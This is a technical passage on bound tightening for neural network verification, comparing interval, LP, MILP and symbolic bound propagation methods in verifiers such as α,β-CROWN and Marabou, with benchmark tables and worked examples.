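Small changes to the weights can also help. After training the one-layer network with 500 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the weights in its first layer and 25% in its second to zero. The test error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of images on which the solver ran out of time fell from 16% to 3%. They did not report how many of these queries closed without branching. (Both of their adversarially trained networks had a penalty in training that pushes weights towards zero, so their results may be better than adversarial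 training alone would give.)

### Counts from current verifiers

Recent papers often report how many queries a verifier solved in total and how many subproblems it explored. Neither number measures how many queries it settled before search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025), for example, reports up to 96% fewer subproblems during branch and bound, which measures the search itself.

The number of queries settled before search can be estimated from data in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), although this paper doesn't report it either. Davis and Wu added a probing step to two verifiers that runs before the search starts. It fixes each unstable ReLU on and then off, tightens the other bounds each time, and records what each setting implies. Their appendix lists the number of queries on which this step was active, and the remaining queries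 had presumably been settled already.

One of the two verifiers was α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It runs a PGD attack first, and this attack found every counterexample that the verifier reported. Subtracting those queries and the ones that reached probing leaves the queries that the initial bounds probably proved infeasible:

| Benchmark | Queries | Counterexample from PGD | Probably proved by initial bounds | Reached probing |
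|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 94 | 51 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 70 | 46 | 84 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 43 | 40 | 117 |

By this estimate, α,β-CROWN settled between 42% and 87% of the queries before probing. The initial bounds settled between 25% and 73% of the queries without a known counterexample. Slightly fewer queries may have reached the search than the table indicates, because probing can also prove a query infeasible.

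The same subtraction also gives a wide range for Marabou, the other verifier. Probing was inactive on 16 of 163 ACAS Xu queries, 91 of 251 MNIST queries and 711 of 1,076 queries about language networks. These numbers are harder to interpret because Davis and Wu do not say how many of the queries were satisfiable or how Marabou closed them.

These early proofs don't show what LP tightening adds in practice, because α,β-CROWN computes its initial bounds with α-CROWN, without an LP solver. Zhao and colleagues point out that α-CROWN cannot be tighter than LP tightening, so a full LP pass would prove at least the same queries if it finished in time. Davis and Wu did not test a full LP pass, so it is unknown how many more queries it would prove on networks of this size.

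## What does the tightening cost, and does it pay when the query stays open?

If tightened bounds do not settle a query, the verifier can still use them to shorten the search. In experiments by Plate and colleagues and in Sosnin and Tsay's *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024), LP bounds cut the average search time by 13% to 58% compared with interval bounds. Tightening took less than ten seconds on average in Sosnin and Tsay's experiments. But the number of problems that finished within the time limit often rose only a little.

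### Counting the work

Interval propagation needs two matrix products per layer, one for the midpoints of the ranges and one for their half-widths. LP tightening needs two linear programs per neuron, and these programs are larger for deeper layers because each includes every earlier layer.

In a network with L hidden layers of n neurons, tightening layer k takes 2n linear programs, each containing the (k − 1)n earlier ReLUs. Summed over all layers, the programs contain n²L(L − 1) ReLUs, which is 200,000 for five layers of 100 neurons and 900,000 for ten. Going from five layers to ten therefore multiplies the work by 4.5, even if the solver's time grows only in proportion to the size of each program. Interval propagation takes only twice as long. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, also warn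 that LP tightening scales badly to deep and large networks.

Tjeng and colleagues call the time spent on bounds *build time* and the time spent on the search *solve time*. Tighter bounds increase build time and usually reduce solve time. If the bounds on the hidden neurons depend only on the input set, they are the same for all nine rival labels of an image, so one build can serve all nine queries.

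### Progressive tightening

Tjeng and colleagues avoid many of the linear programs through *progressive tightening*. The verifier moves on to a slower method only if the result could still change how it encodes the ReLU. For each neuron after the first layer, it does the following:

1. Compute the upper bound by interval arithmetic. If it is at most 0, the ReLU is always off, so stop.
2. Compute the lower bound by interval arithmetic. If it is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, so stop.
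3. Solve the linear program that maximises the pre-activation value, and keep the smaller of the two upper bounds. If it is at most 0, stop.
4. Solve the linear program that minimises the value, and keep the larger of the two lower bounds. If it is still negative, encode the ReLU as unstable with the best bounds found.

In the earlier worked example, interval arithmetic bounds b₁ between −3 and 1 and b₂ between −2 and 2, so both ReLUs go on to step 3. The first linear program for b₁ lowers its upper bound to 0, and the verifier skips the second. For b₂ it solves both programs and gets the same bounds as interval arithmetic. Only one of the three linear programs it solved improved a bound.

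Stopping early does not weaken the encoding of the query, because the equation for a stable ReLU contains neither l nor u. But it can loosen the next layer's interval bounds, because a ReLU that is stably on may pass on a wider range than a linear program would have given. More neurons in that layer may then need linear programs.

The same idea works for the maximum over labels: the verifier stops tightening a label's score once its upper bound falls below another label's lower bound. Zhao and colleagues also apply it inside a single MILP solve. While the solver maximises a neuron's value, the proven upper bound on that value falls, and they stop the solver when the bound reaches zero.

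The time progressive tightening takes depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many interval arithmetic leaves unstable. Tjeng and colleagues tested a residual CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, yet their verifier took 15 seconds per image on average, including the search.

### What happens when each optimisation is removed

Tjeng and colleagues removed one optimisation at a time from their verifier and measured the mean time per image for each of the two stages. They used the small convolutional MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method for ε = 0.1.

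| Version | Build (s) | Solve (s) | Total (s) | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Bounds ignore the ε-box | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3% |

The full verifier spends 98% of its time on building. Most queries on this network need no branching, so little search is left to shorten.

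Without progressive tightening, the verifier goes straight to linear programs for all 1,668 neurons after the first layer, solving up to 3,336 per image. The build time more than doubles, but the number of nodes stays the same.

In the third version, the verifier computes bounds that hold for every legal image and reuses them for all queries. The build time in the table excludes the 3,593 seconds spent computing these bounds. Spread over the 10,000 MNIST test images, that would add only 0.36 seconds each, so this version still saves build time. But it saves less than 2 seconds per image and adds 56 seconds of search, so reusing bounds makes verification slower overall here.

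The last version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Build time rises about 1,300-fold, and Tjeng and colleagues do not explain why. Part of the reason may be that a range from −M to M always contains zero. If the verifier used such ranges for every neuron, it could not encode any ReLU as stable, and each linear program would contain thousands of triangles.

These times also depend on the solver. The full verifier took 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 with GLPK, both open source. With GLPK, it timed out on almost 4% of the images.

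None of the four versions uses interval bounds alone, so the test can't show whether the linear programs save more time than they take. It does show that an LP pass should start with interval bounds, use the ε-box and keep separate values for l and u.

### Interval and LP bounds with both stages timed

Sosnin and Tsay made that comparison on neural networks that imitate a model predictive controller, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over a forecast of the system. They trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons and 100 with one layer of 60, all for the same system with four state variables.

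One of their problems, reachability, is to find how far the system's state can get in a given direction after four time steps. The controller network chooses an action at every step, so the whole problem behaves like one deep network containing four copies of the controller. With the six-layer controllers, this network has 24 hidden layers.

The table gives average times for one direction. A MILP solver did the search, with a one-hour limit. The search averages include only the problems that every method solved.

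| Bounds | Six layers: tightening (s) | Six layers: search (s) | Six layers: solved of 100 | One layer: tightening (s) | One layer: search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.03 | 996 | 76 | 0.03 | 63 |
| CROWN | 1.35 | 933 | 73 | 0.53 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 | 4.0 | 50 |
| One layer at a time | 1.65 | 809 | 76 | 0.52 | 65 |
| LP, triangle | 9.4 | 423 | 86 | 3.6 | 44 |
| LP, four parts | 85 | 272 | 96 | 36 | 30 |
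| MILP | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 | 431 | 7.8 |

(The "four parts" version splits each neuron's weighted sum into four groups with their own bounds, which gives a tighter relaxation than the triangle but larger linear programs. Every method solved all 100 one-layer problems.)

On the six-layer controllers, the triangle LPs take about 9 seconds and save 573 seconds of search. They also raise the number of solved problems from 76 to 86. On the one-layer controllers, they take 3.6 seconds and save 19. The four-part LPs are worth the time they take on the six-layer controllers but not on the one-layer controllers, where they take 36 seconds and save 33.

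For a single direction, MILP tightening takes longer than searching with interval bounds. But a reachability analysis usually covers several directions, and the same hidden-neuron bounds apply to all of them. By these averages, MILP tightening takes less total time than the triangle LPs from the third direction on, and less than the four-part LPs from the fourth. Sosnin and Tsay point out that the MILP bounds give an exact box around the reachable states, which may be enough to prove safety without further search.

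A good controller brings the system back towards its target, so the true ranges of the state shrink at each step. The MILP bounds shrank with them, while the LP bounds grew exponentially, though much more slowly than the interval bounds.

The triangle LPs were also faster than α-CROWN on the deep problem and gave tighter bounds. α-CROWN can match those bounds if it runs to convergence, but Sosnin and Tsay stopped it after 20 iterations, which already took seven times as long as the LPs. Networks this small benefit little from a graphics processor, so the comparison may not hold for image classifiers.

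LP tightening helped much less with their other problem, finding the largest difference between the network's action and the original controller's. On the six-layer networks, it took 0.67 seconds and cut the search from 1,238 to 1,081 seconds, but the solver finished 67 of the 100 problems with or without it. MILP tightening raised that to 73. Sosnin and Tsay say the gain was small because most of the difficulty comes from the encoding of the original controller, which bounds on the network's neurons do not simplify. They still recommend the tightest bounds for this problem, since even MILP tightening took only 5 seconds.

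### LP or MILP tightening?

Badilla and colleagues compared the two on 96 MNIST networks. They varied the networks across four architectures, two kinds of penalty on large weights during training, three strengths of each, and four thresholds below which they set weights to zero. The solver had up to an hour for each bound.

LP bounds were close to MILP bounds on most networks. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, an LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. LP tightening was faster than MILP tightening, and its running time varied less with the penalty and the threshold.

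Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in verification queries at ε = 0.18, with one network per architecture and ten images for each. The solver searched the box for the image that was closest to being misclassified, or the most strongly misclassified if any were, with a limit of one hour. It solved the most queries to proven optimality with MILP bounds, followed by LP bounds. LP bounds gave better results overall when they instead counted the queries on which the solver came within 1% of the optimum.

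The 1% criterion is probably the more useful one for verification. Gurobi computes the gap as the distance between the best solution found and the limit the solver has proved, divided by the size of the best solution. If the gap is below 1%, both numbers have the same sign, which is enough for a verdict. If they are positive, the solver has found a counterexample, and if they are negative, none exists.

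All the methods reached the 1% gap on the shallower networks. LP bounds did better than MILP bounds on the network with two layers of 800 neurons, while MILP bounds did best on the deepest networks. With only ten queries per architecture, these differences could partly be chance. The test also favours MILP bounds, because it gave every query a full hour of search however long the tightening had taken.

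The third method in this comparison, which Badilla and colleagues call "naive", is not interval propagation. It gives every neuron in a layer the same range, from −B to B, where

B = (largest row sum of absolute weights) × (largest upper bound in the previous layer) + (largest absolute bias).

For the earlier neuron x = 2p − 3q + 1, with p between 0 and 1 and q between 0.2 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.5 to 2.4. If this neuron is alone in its layer, the naive formula gives B = 5·1 + 1 = 6, so the range is −6 to 6. A naive range is always symmetric around zero, so it can never be used to prove a ReLU stable. The naive results therefore understate what interval propagation could do. But naive bounds worked about as well as the others on the shallower networks, which suggests that interval bounds would be enough there too.

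Researchers disagree about where in a network to use the slower methods. Badilla and colleagues suggest naive bounds in the first layers, LP bounds in the middle and MILP bounds in the deepest layers, where LP bounds are loosest. Sosnin and Tsay suggest trying tight methods early and faster ones later, as Singh and colleagues' verifier RefineZono mostly does. Using tight methods early helps because MILPs for early layers contain few on/off variables and tighter early bounds improve the bounds in every later layer. Sosnin and Tsay consider the best combination an open question.

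Plate and colleagues left MILP tightening out of their 2025 study altogether because, they argue, it quickly takes more effort than it saves.

### Including fewer layers in each problem

Zhao and colleagues make MILP tightening faster by leaving out distant layers. Their rolling-horizon method fixes a number H, the most layers of weights that one MILP may contain. With H = 2 and four hidden layers, it works as follows:

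1. Bound the first layer by interval arithmetic.
2. Bound the second layer with MILPs that start at the input.
3. Bound the third layer with MILPs that start at the outputs of the first.
4. Bound the fourth layer with MILPs that start at the outputs of the second.

Each MILP lets the neurons at its starting layer vary independently within their ranges. This can only add possibilities, so the bounds remain valid. Setting H = 1 would amount to interval propagation, and setting H to the network's depth gives ordinary MILP tightening.

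The evaluation used the 85 MNIST queries from the verification competition, with H between 2 and 5 depending on depth. After the tightening, a MILP solver tried to settle each query. The total time limit was 20 minutes.

| Bounds | Tightening (s) | Final MILP (s) | Total (s) | Settled of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3.5 | 709 | 712 | 37 |
| CROWN | 3.5 | 346 | 349 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 4.9 | 341 | 346 | 61 |
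| MILP, all earlier layers | 121 | 81 | 202 | 79 |
| MILP, rolling horizon | 90 | 65 | 155 | 80 |

MILP tightening was more than worth the time it took on these queries. The rolling horizon settled one more query than full MILP tightening and took about a quarter less time. Within five minutes, it also settled one query that no complete verifier in the competition had settled.

These times are so short partly because of the hardware. Zhao and colleagues requested 512 processor threads, so they could tighten all 256 neurons of a layer at once, and they stopped each MILP after 30 seconds. On a machine with eight threads, the tightening could take up to 64 times as long, which would exceed the 20-minute limit. The cutoff was also essential. When they tested one query without it, tightening two of the layers took more than four hours, but the additional time stabilised hardly any more neurons.

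The faster methods still settled more queries when the time budget was short, because they could start searching almost immediately. The comparison doesn't include LP tightening, so it doesn't show how much of the gain linear programs could have achieved with fewer processors.

Shortening the bounding problems too far removes most of the benefit. In Sosnin and Tsay's controller experiments, bounding one layer at a time took less than 2 seconds on the deep problem, but the solver finished no more problems than with interval bounds.

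### Changing the network instead

Plate and colleagues tested LP tightening on the 1,080 small networks whose bound widths appear in an earlier section. The task was to find each network's smallest output over its whole input domain within 300 seconds. On networks that the solver finished with both kinds of bounds, LP bounds cut the geometric mean time by 43%. They do not say whether this time includes the tightening itself. The number of networks solved rose only from 911 to 912.

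Training had a far larger effect. The solver ran on each network twice, once with interval bounds and once with LP bounds. It finished 151 of 360 runs on the 180 networks trained without a penalty on large weights, and 352 of 360 on otherwise identical networks trained with a moderate penalty on the sum of absolute weights. A moderate penalty sometimes also made the networks more accurate on new data, though a large one made them less accurate.

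Rescaling the weights after training, without changing the network's function, helped much less. It reduced solving time by 6% on its own and by 53% with LP tightening. But with both, the solver finished 299 of 360 problems instead of 303. A few networks with very large speedups may account for much of the average gain.

Lastruccio and colleagues studied pruning, which removes small weights or whole neurons and then retrains the rest. They trained 1,040 networks with about 10,000 to 200,000 parameters, some to approximate a test function and others a chemical process. Pruning made the optimisation 10 to 10,000 times faster, with the largest speedups on the largest networks. For many of the unpruned networks, the optimisation reached the two-hour time limit.

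Pruning helps partly because it tightens interval bounds without any linear programs. Interval propagation multiplies half-widths by the absolute values of the weights, so setting a weight to zero can't increase any half-width. A ReLU can't widen a range either, so no later range becomes wider. This proof holds only while the other weights stay fixed. Retraining could widen the ranges again, but in the experiments they narrowed as pruning increased.

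Removing a weight can narrow a ReLU's input range and still make the ReLU unstable, because it can also shift the range so that it contains zero. For example, if the input is x = p − q + 0.2, with p between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 0.5, then x lies between 0.7 and 2.2 and the ReLU is stably on. Removing p narrows the range to between −0.3 and 0.2, which contains zero, so the ReLU is no longer stable.

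How much pruning a network needs depends on the method. For the largest networks, removing 99% of the individual weights made the problem solvable. Removing 80% of the neurons also worked, as did removing 60% after training with a penalty designed to push whole neurons to zero. Pruning reduced accuracy only slightly in large networks but could reduce it severely in small, deep ones.

Both studies concern optimisation over a whole input domain, not robustness around one image, but verification can benefit too. When Tjeng and colleagues set most of the weights of their one-layer network to zero, the mean time per image fell from 312 to 70 seconds.

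Unlike bound tightening, pruning changes the function the network computes. A property proved for the pruned network may not hold for the original, so the user has to deploy the pruned version.

### When the linear programs are wasted

LP tightening is wasted on a query that a faster method would have settled. An attack can often find a counterexample within seconds, and interval bounds alone can prove most MNIST images robust on networks trained with such bounds. Running both methods before solving any linear programs adds little time if neither settles the query.

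Many of the linear programs are also wasted. If a ReLU is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, no valid bounds can prove it stable. Its two linear programs can at best shrink its triangle, and sometimes, as with b₂, they don't change it. Such ReLUs are most common when the input set is the network's whole domain.

Even a large reduction in search time may not be enough to solve the hardest queries. If better bounds halve a ten-hour search, it still exceeds a one-hour limit. This may be why the LP bounds of Plate and colleagues saved a lot of time on the problems that both versions solved, but allowed the solver to finish only one more.

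On a very large network, tightening alone may use up the time limit. The verifier can guard against this by giving the linear programs their own, shorter limit. If that limit runs out partway through, the neurons the verifier has not reached keep their interval bounds, and the search can begin.

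## Do current verifiers still solve linear programs to get their bounds?

By default, current verifiers mostly do not solve linear programs to get their bounds. α,β-CROWN and Marabou both use *symbolic bound propagation*, which carries linear functions back through the network and needs no LP solver. Linear programs remain in Marabou's search, in checks on subproblems that bound propagation cannot settle, and in optional tightening for hard queries. Symbolic bound propagation computes an approximate solution of the same linear program, so the change is smaller than it looks.

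### Substituting back to the input

To find a lower bound on a neuron's pre-activation value, CROWN and DeepPoly work backwards from that neuron:

1. Write the value as a linear function of the previous layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each output by a line in that ReLU's own pre-activation value. If the output has a positive coefficient, use a line below the ReLU's graph. If the coefficient is negative, use a line above it.
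3. Substitute the layer's equations, which gives a linear function of the outputs one layer earlier. Repeat from step 2 until only the inputs remain.
4. Evaluate the function at the corner of the input box where it is smallest.

The steps for an upper bound are the same, except that "above" and "below" are swapped in step 2 and step 4 takes the largest value. A stable ReLU needs no approximation.

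For an unstable ReLU, the line above is the upper side of the triangle, y = u(x − l)/(u − l). The line below is y = αx, where the slope α is any number from 0 to 1. Slopes 0 and 1 give the triangle's two lower sides, and every slope in between gives a line that touches the graph only at zero. The verifier needs bounds on the earlier neurons for both lines, so it first runs the same procedure on those neurons, layer by layer.

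The earlier hand calculation of b₁ ≤ 0 was an instance of this method. The other neuron of that layer, b₂ = h₁ − h₂, shows why the slope matters. Its upper bound uses the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂:

b₂ ≤ (a₁/2 + 1) − αa₂ = (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 1

With α = 0, the right-hand side is at most 2, which is exact. With α = 1, it can reach 3, which is looser than the interval bound of 2.

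Each substitution is a matrix multiplication, and a verifier can do it for many neurons and subproblems at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for this kind of work, while LP solvers make little use of them.

### Why it cannot beat the linear program on the same triangles

The linear program already contains y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, and adding α times the first to (1 − α) times the second gives the line y ≥ αx. The other steps only add multiples of the upper lines, the layer equations and the limits of the box. The final bound is therefore a weighted sum of LP constraints, with no negative weight on any inequality.

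Such a set of weights is a *feasible solution of the dual*, a second linear program for finding the weights that give the best bound. Any feasible solution gives a valid bound, but never a tighter one than the original linear program's optimum.

The function z = max(x, 0) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 0, which the linear program finds. Bound propagation gives z ≥ (α − ½)x, so its lower bound is −0.5 when α is 0 or 1. When α = ½, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0. This best choice of α weights the triangle's two lower sides equally, which a method that always keeps just one side cannot do.

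α-CROWN searches for good slopes. It starts from a simple rule, computes the bound and its derivative with respect to every slope, moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, and sets any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end. *Fast and Complete*, which introduced this as a bounding method for branch and bound, notes that the best slopes can reach the LP's bound if both methods use the same pre-activation bounds. The gradient steps may stop short of the best slopes, but any slopes in the range give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop whenever it likes.

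### How α-CROWN can still beat an LP in practice

The condition about using the same pre-activation bounds matters because a linear program needs fixed l and u to define its triangles. In α-CROWN, the bounds on hidden neurons also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so improving those slopes changes the later triangles during optimisation. An LP solver cannot do this, because the upper line contains products and quotients of l and u, and making them variables would make the problem nonlinear.

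The example network's output y = 2·max(b₁, 0) + max(b₂, 0) shows the effect. The query was whether y ≥ 2.5 is possible. Bound propagation proves b₁ ≤ 0, which leaves y = max(b₂, 0). If the verifier uses slope 1 in the first layer, which DeepPoly's area rule permits here because the two choices tie, it gets bounds of −3 and 3 for b₂. The upper line for max(b₂, 0) is then (b₂ + 3)/2. A linear program on these triangles limits b₂ to at most 2, but the upper line still allows y = 2.5 at b₂ = 2, so the program fails to prove the query infeasible.

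With slope 0 in the first layer, the bounds on b₂ become −2 and 2, and the upper line drops to (b₂ + 2)/2. Bound propagation then gives y ≤ 2, which settles the query without an LP solver.

*Fast and Complete* plots the same effect on a real query. A linear program built on hidden-layer bounds from unoptimised slopes gave a much tighter output bound than bound propagation with those slopes. Once the slopes were being optimised, bound propagation soon gave a tighter bound than that linear program. A new linear program built on the optimised hidden-layer bounds was slightly tighter still.

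This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' point that α-CROWN cannot be tighter than LP tightening, because they mean the full pass over every hidden neuron, which also proves y ≤ 2 in the example. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the shortcut of taking hidden-layer bounds from a fast method and solving a linear program only at the output. In 2020, most verifiers based on branch and bound used that shortcut.

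### Branch and bound with few linear programs

*Fast and Complete* replaced nearly all the linear programs (LPs) in a verifier with optimised bound propagation. The verifier processes up to 400 subproblems at once on a GPU and calls an LP solver only when 12,000 subproblems remain unsettled.

It cannot drop the LP solver entirely, because plain bound propagation forgets the assumptions that define a subproblem. Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2 and output

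f = max(x, 0) + max(x − 1, 0) + 1.

The output is always positive. The subproblem in which the first ReLU is off and the second is on contains no inputs, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. Bound propagation replaces the ReLUs by 0 and x − 1, gets f = x, and evaluates this over the whole box, so its lower bound is −2. The verifier can't prove that the output is positive from this bound, and it has no ReLUs left to split because both are already fixed. A linear program includes both assumptions as constraints, so solving it reveals the contradiction.

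The paper proves that branch and bound on ReLUs is incomplete if the verifier uses only this kind of bound propagation. The method becomes complete if the verifier also uses linear programs to detect every empty subproblem that it cannot split further.

The experiments tested whether CIFAR-10 classifiers could output one given wrong label. Each verifier had one processor core, one GPU and an hour per query.

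| Verifier | Bounds | Base network, easy: time (s) | Base, easy: subproblems | Base, hard: time (s) | Base, hard: timed out | Deep network: time (s) | Deep: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | LP | 523 | 585 | 2,875 | 35.2% | 2,855 | 54.0% |
| GNN-online | LP | 207 | 269 | 1,255 | 15.6% | 1,846 | 18.4% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | GPU, no LP | 16 | 1,371 | 628 | 13.4% | 230 | 4.4% |
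| *Fast and Complete* | GPU, few LPs | 12 | 2,589 | 634 | 13.0% | 82 | 1.6% |

The fairest comparison is with BaBSR, because both verifiers use the same rule to choose which ReLU to split. On the easy queries, the new verifier explored more than four times as many subproblems but was 44 times faster. It spent about 5 milliseconds per subproblem, while BaBSR spent about 0.9 seconds. Part of that difference comes from hardware, because the LP-based verifiers could not use the GPU to solve their linear programs. On the hard queries, the advantage over the best LP-based verifier was only a factor of two, and Lagrangian decomposition did as well as the new verifier.

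β-CROWN (2021) then found a way to keep the assumptions without an LP solver. As Shmuel and Katz describe it, it encodes the constraints of split neurons through additional parameters that the verifier can optimise. In the stuck subproblem, x − 1 ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so for any β₁ and β₂ that are not negative,

f ≥ x − β₁(x − 1) + β₂x.

If β₁ = β₂ + 1, x cancels and the right-hand side equals β₁. The verifier can make this lower bound arbitrarily large, which is possible only because the subproblem is empty. The bound is already positive at β₁ = 1, so the verifier can discard the subproblem. α,β-CROWN is named after the slopes α and the multipliers β.

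### Using information that the plain linear program lacks

So far, bound propagation has only matched the quality of the linear program's hidden-layer bounds. Several later methods add constraints to bound propagation that the basic LP pass does not have.

INVPROP (2023) uses the unsafe condition, as Ehlers's Planet did with linear programs in 2017. In the earlier query h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5, every counterexample makes h₁ + h₂ − 2.5 zero or positive. For any γ ≥ 0, it therefore satisfies

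x₁ ≥ x₁ − γ(h₁ + h₂ − 2.5).

The first layer's upper lines give h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, and substituting this turns the right-hand side into (1 − γ)x₁ + 0.5γ. Setting γ = 0 gives only the box's own limit, x₁ ≥ −1, while γ = 1 gives x₁ ≥ 0.5, the same bound as the linear program. INVPROP optimises γ together with the slopes, so it can tighten bounds this way for any hidden neuron without an LP solver.

Clip-and-Verify (Zhou et al., 2025) uses linear inequalities that bound propagation already produces. If a counterexample requires x₁ + 2 ≥ 2.5, the verifier can cut the input box down to x₁ ≥ 0.5 and compute tighter bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. It can also use the inequalities to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds directly. Both steps run on the GPU without an external solver. The method applies them to subproblems throughout the search, which can sharply reduce the number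 of subproblems.

Other methods add *cutting planes*, or cuts, which are inequalities that remove part of the relaxation but no real solution. The constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which gave the exact bound on b₁ in the worked example, is a cut. Cuts that link several ReLUs, as this one does, can give tighter bounds than the convex relaxation barrier allows.

Finding useful cuts is the hard part. GCP-CROWN (2022) gets them from a MILP solver and gives each cut a multiplier in the bound propagation. The solver still runs, but it supplies these inequalities while the GPU computes the bounds.

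BICCOS (2024) gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose that the verifier has proved a subproblem infeasible in which ReLUs 1 and 2 are on and ReLU 3 is off. With rᵢ = 1 for "on" and rᵢ = 0 for "off", the cut is

r₁ + r₂ − r₃ ≤ 1.

The left side of the cut equals 2 for the refuted combination and at most 1 for each of the other seven, so the cut removes only the refuted one. Davis and Wu explain that the cut applies everywhere in the search tree, including in subproblems where the verifier has not yet split these three ReLUs. BICCOS derives its cuts from refuted subproblems, so it cannot help settle a query before the search starts.

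### Where Marabou uses linear programs

Marabou grew out of Reluplex, which was built around the simplex method for linear programs, and it still relies on that method more than α,β-CROWN does. But it no longer gets most of its bounds that way. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues list seven ways to tighten bounds:

- interval bound propagation
- an older form of symbolic bound propagation
- DeepPoly/CROWN, which is the default
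- LP tightening
- MILP tightening
- forward-backward analysis
- iterative propagation

The last four call an external solver, so the user has to turn them on. The chosen method runs again at every new subproblem, using the latest bounds.

Before any of this, the preprocessor propagates bounds, merges equal variables and removes constant ones. It also prepares the ReLUs for splitting. For y = max(x, 0), it adds a variable a = y − x, which is never negative. Assuming the ReLU is on then means setting a ≤ 0, and assuming it is off means setting y ≤ 0. A split therefore only changes a bound. Adding an equation instead would force the simplex solver to rebuild its working data. Wu and colleagues found that splitting this way more than halves the simplex solver's running time.

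Marabou solves linear programs during the search. At each subproblem, it looks for a point that satisfies the relaxed constraints, then uses the simplex method to reduce the point's total violation of the exact ReLU constraints. If the total reaches zero, the point is a real counterexample. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, the subproblem is infeasible. Marabou can do this with its own simplex solver or with Gurobi. It can also compute bounds and then pass the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP, because Gurobi and Marabou's own search each sometimes succeed on queries where the other fails.

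Marabou kept the simplex method and still came second overall in the 2023 verification competition, where it had the highest score among verifiers that run without a GPU.

### Linear programs with a few better constraints

In 2026, Shmuel and Katz tested whether Marabou benefits from slower, tighter bounds at the very start. Their method, *partial multi-neuron relaxation*, changes only the initial tightening and leaves the rest of the search to DeepPoly:

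1. Run DeepPoly, and stop if the bounds already contradict each other.
2. Score the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from those that choose which neuron to split, and pick two or three with high scores from one layer.
3. Write down inequalities that combine these neurons.
4. Find a valid constant for each inequality with a generalised version of INVPROP. To tighten it, try every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keep the weakest of the resulting bounds, which is valid for all of them.
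5. Solve linear programs with Gurobi, in a forward and a backward pass, with the new inequalities included.
6. Repeat up to ten times, or until no bound changes.

The number of neurons has to stay small because the number of sign patterns in step 3 grows exponentially. Two neurons give 4 patterns, three give 20 and four would give 72.

A small network in the paper shows how the method can finish a proof before the search. The property to prove is that the output is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, which is too low to prove it. After the method combines two neurons of the second hidden layer and solves the linear programs, the lower bound rises to 0.1. A negative output is therefore impossible, and the query is infeasible.

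The experiments used 344 robustness queries on MNIST classifiers, with a time limit of almost four hours per query. Shmuel and Katz also ran the linear programs without the new inequalities, and a version that combines neurons throughout the network. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved with each kind of initial tightening.

| Activation functions | Queries | DeepPoly | LPs only | Partial multi-neuron | Multi-neuron, whole network |
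|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 194 | 301 | 94 |

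In the "LPs only" column, solving linear programs at the start settled one more query than DeepPoly on one network and nine fewer on another. The linear programs were worth the time only when they included inequalities that link several neurons. Those inequalities also have to be few, because generating them for the whole network used up the time limit on most queries.

About two thirds of the gain over DeepPoly comes from one network, which has eight layers of 100 neurons. On dozens of easy queries, plain DeepPoly was faster because the additional tightening was unnecessary. Repeating the tightening added little. A single round already solved 298 queries, in less time on average.

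None of the six networks uses only ordinary ReLUs, so the results may not carry over to the networks in other papers. Shmuel and Katz also do not report how many queries the initial tightening settled by itself, so the gain could come from proofs before the search, from a shorter search, or from both.

### Trying each ReLU both ways

The probing step of Davis and Wu, which tries each unstable ReLU on and then off, can also tighten bounds before the search. In the earlier example with two copies of one ReLU, z = max(x, 0) − max(x, 0) with x between −1 and 1, the linear program gives an upper bound of 0.5. If the first ReLU is on, then x ≥ 0, so the second is on too and z = 0. If the first is off, the second is also off, and again z = 0. Since one of the two cases must hold, probing proves that z is always 0, provided that the tightening carries each assumption over to the second copy.

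A probe can produce three kinds of result:

- If one state is impossible, the ReLU is stable in the other.
- If one state forces another ReLU on or off, the verifier records the implication.
- For every other neuron, the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds are valid without any assumption, and they may be tighter than before.

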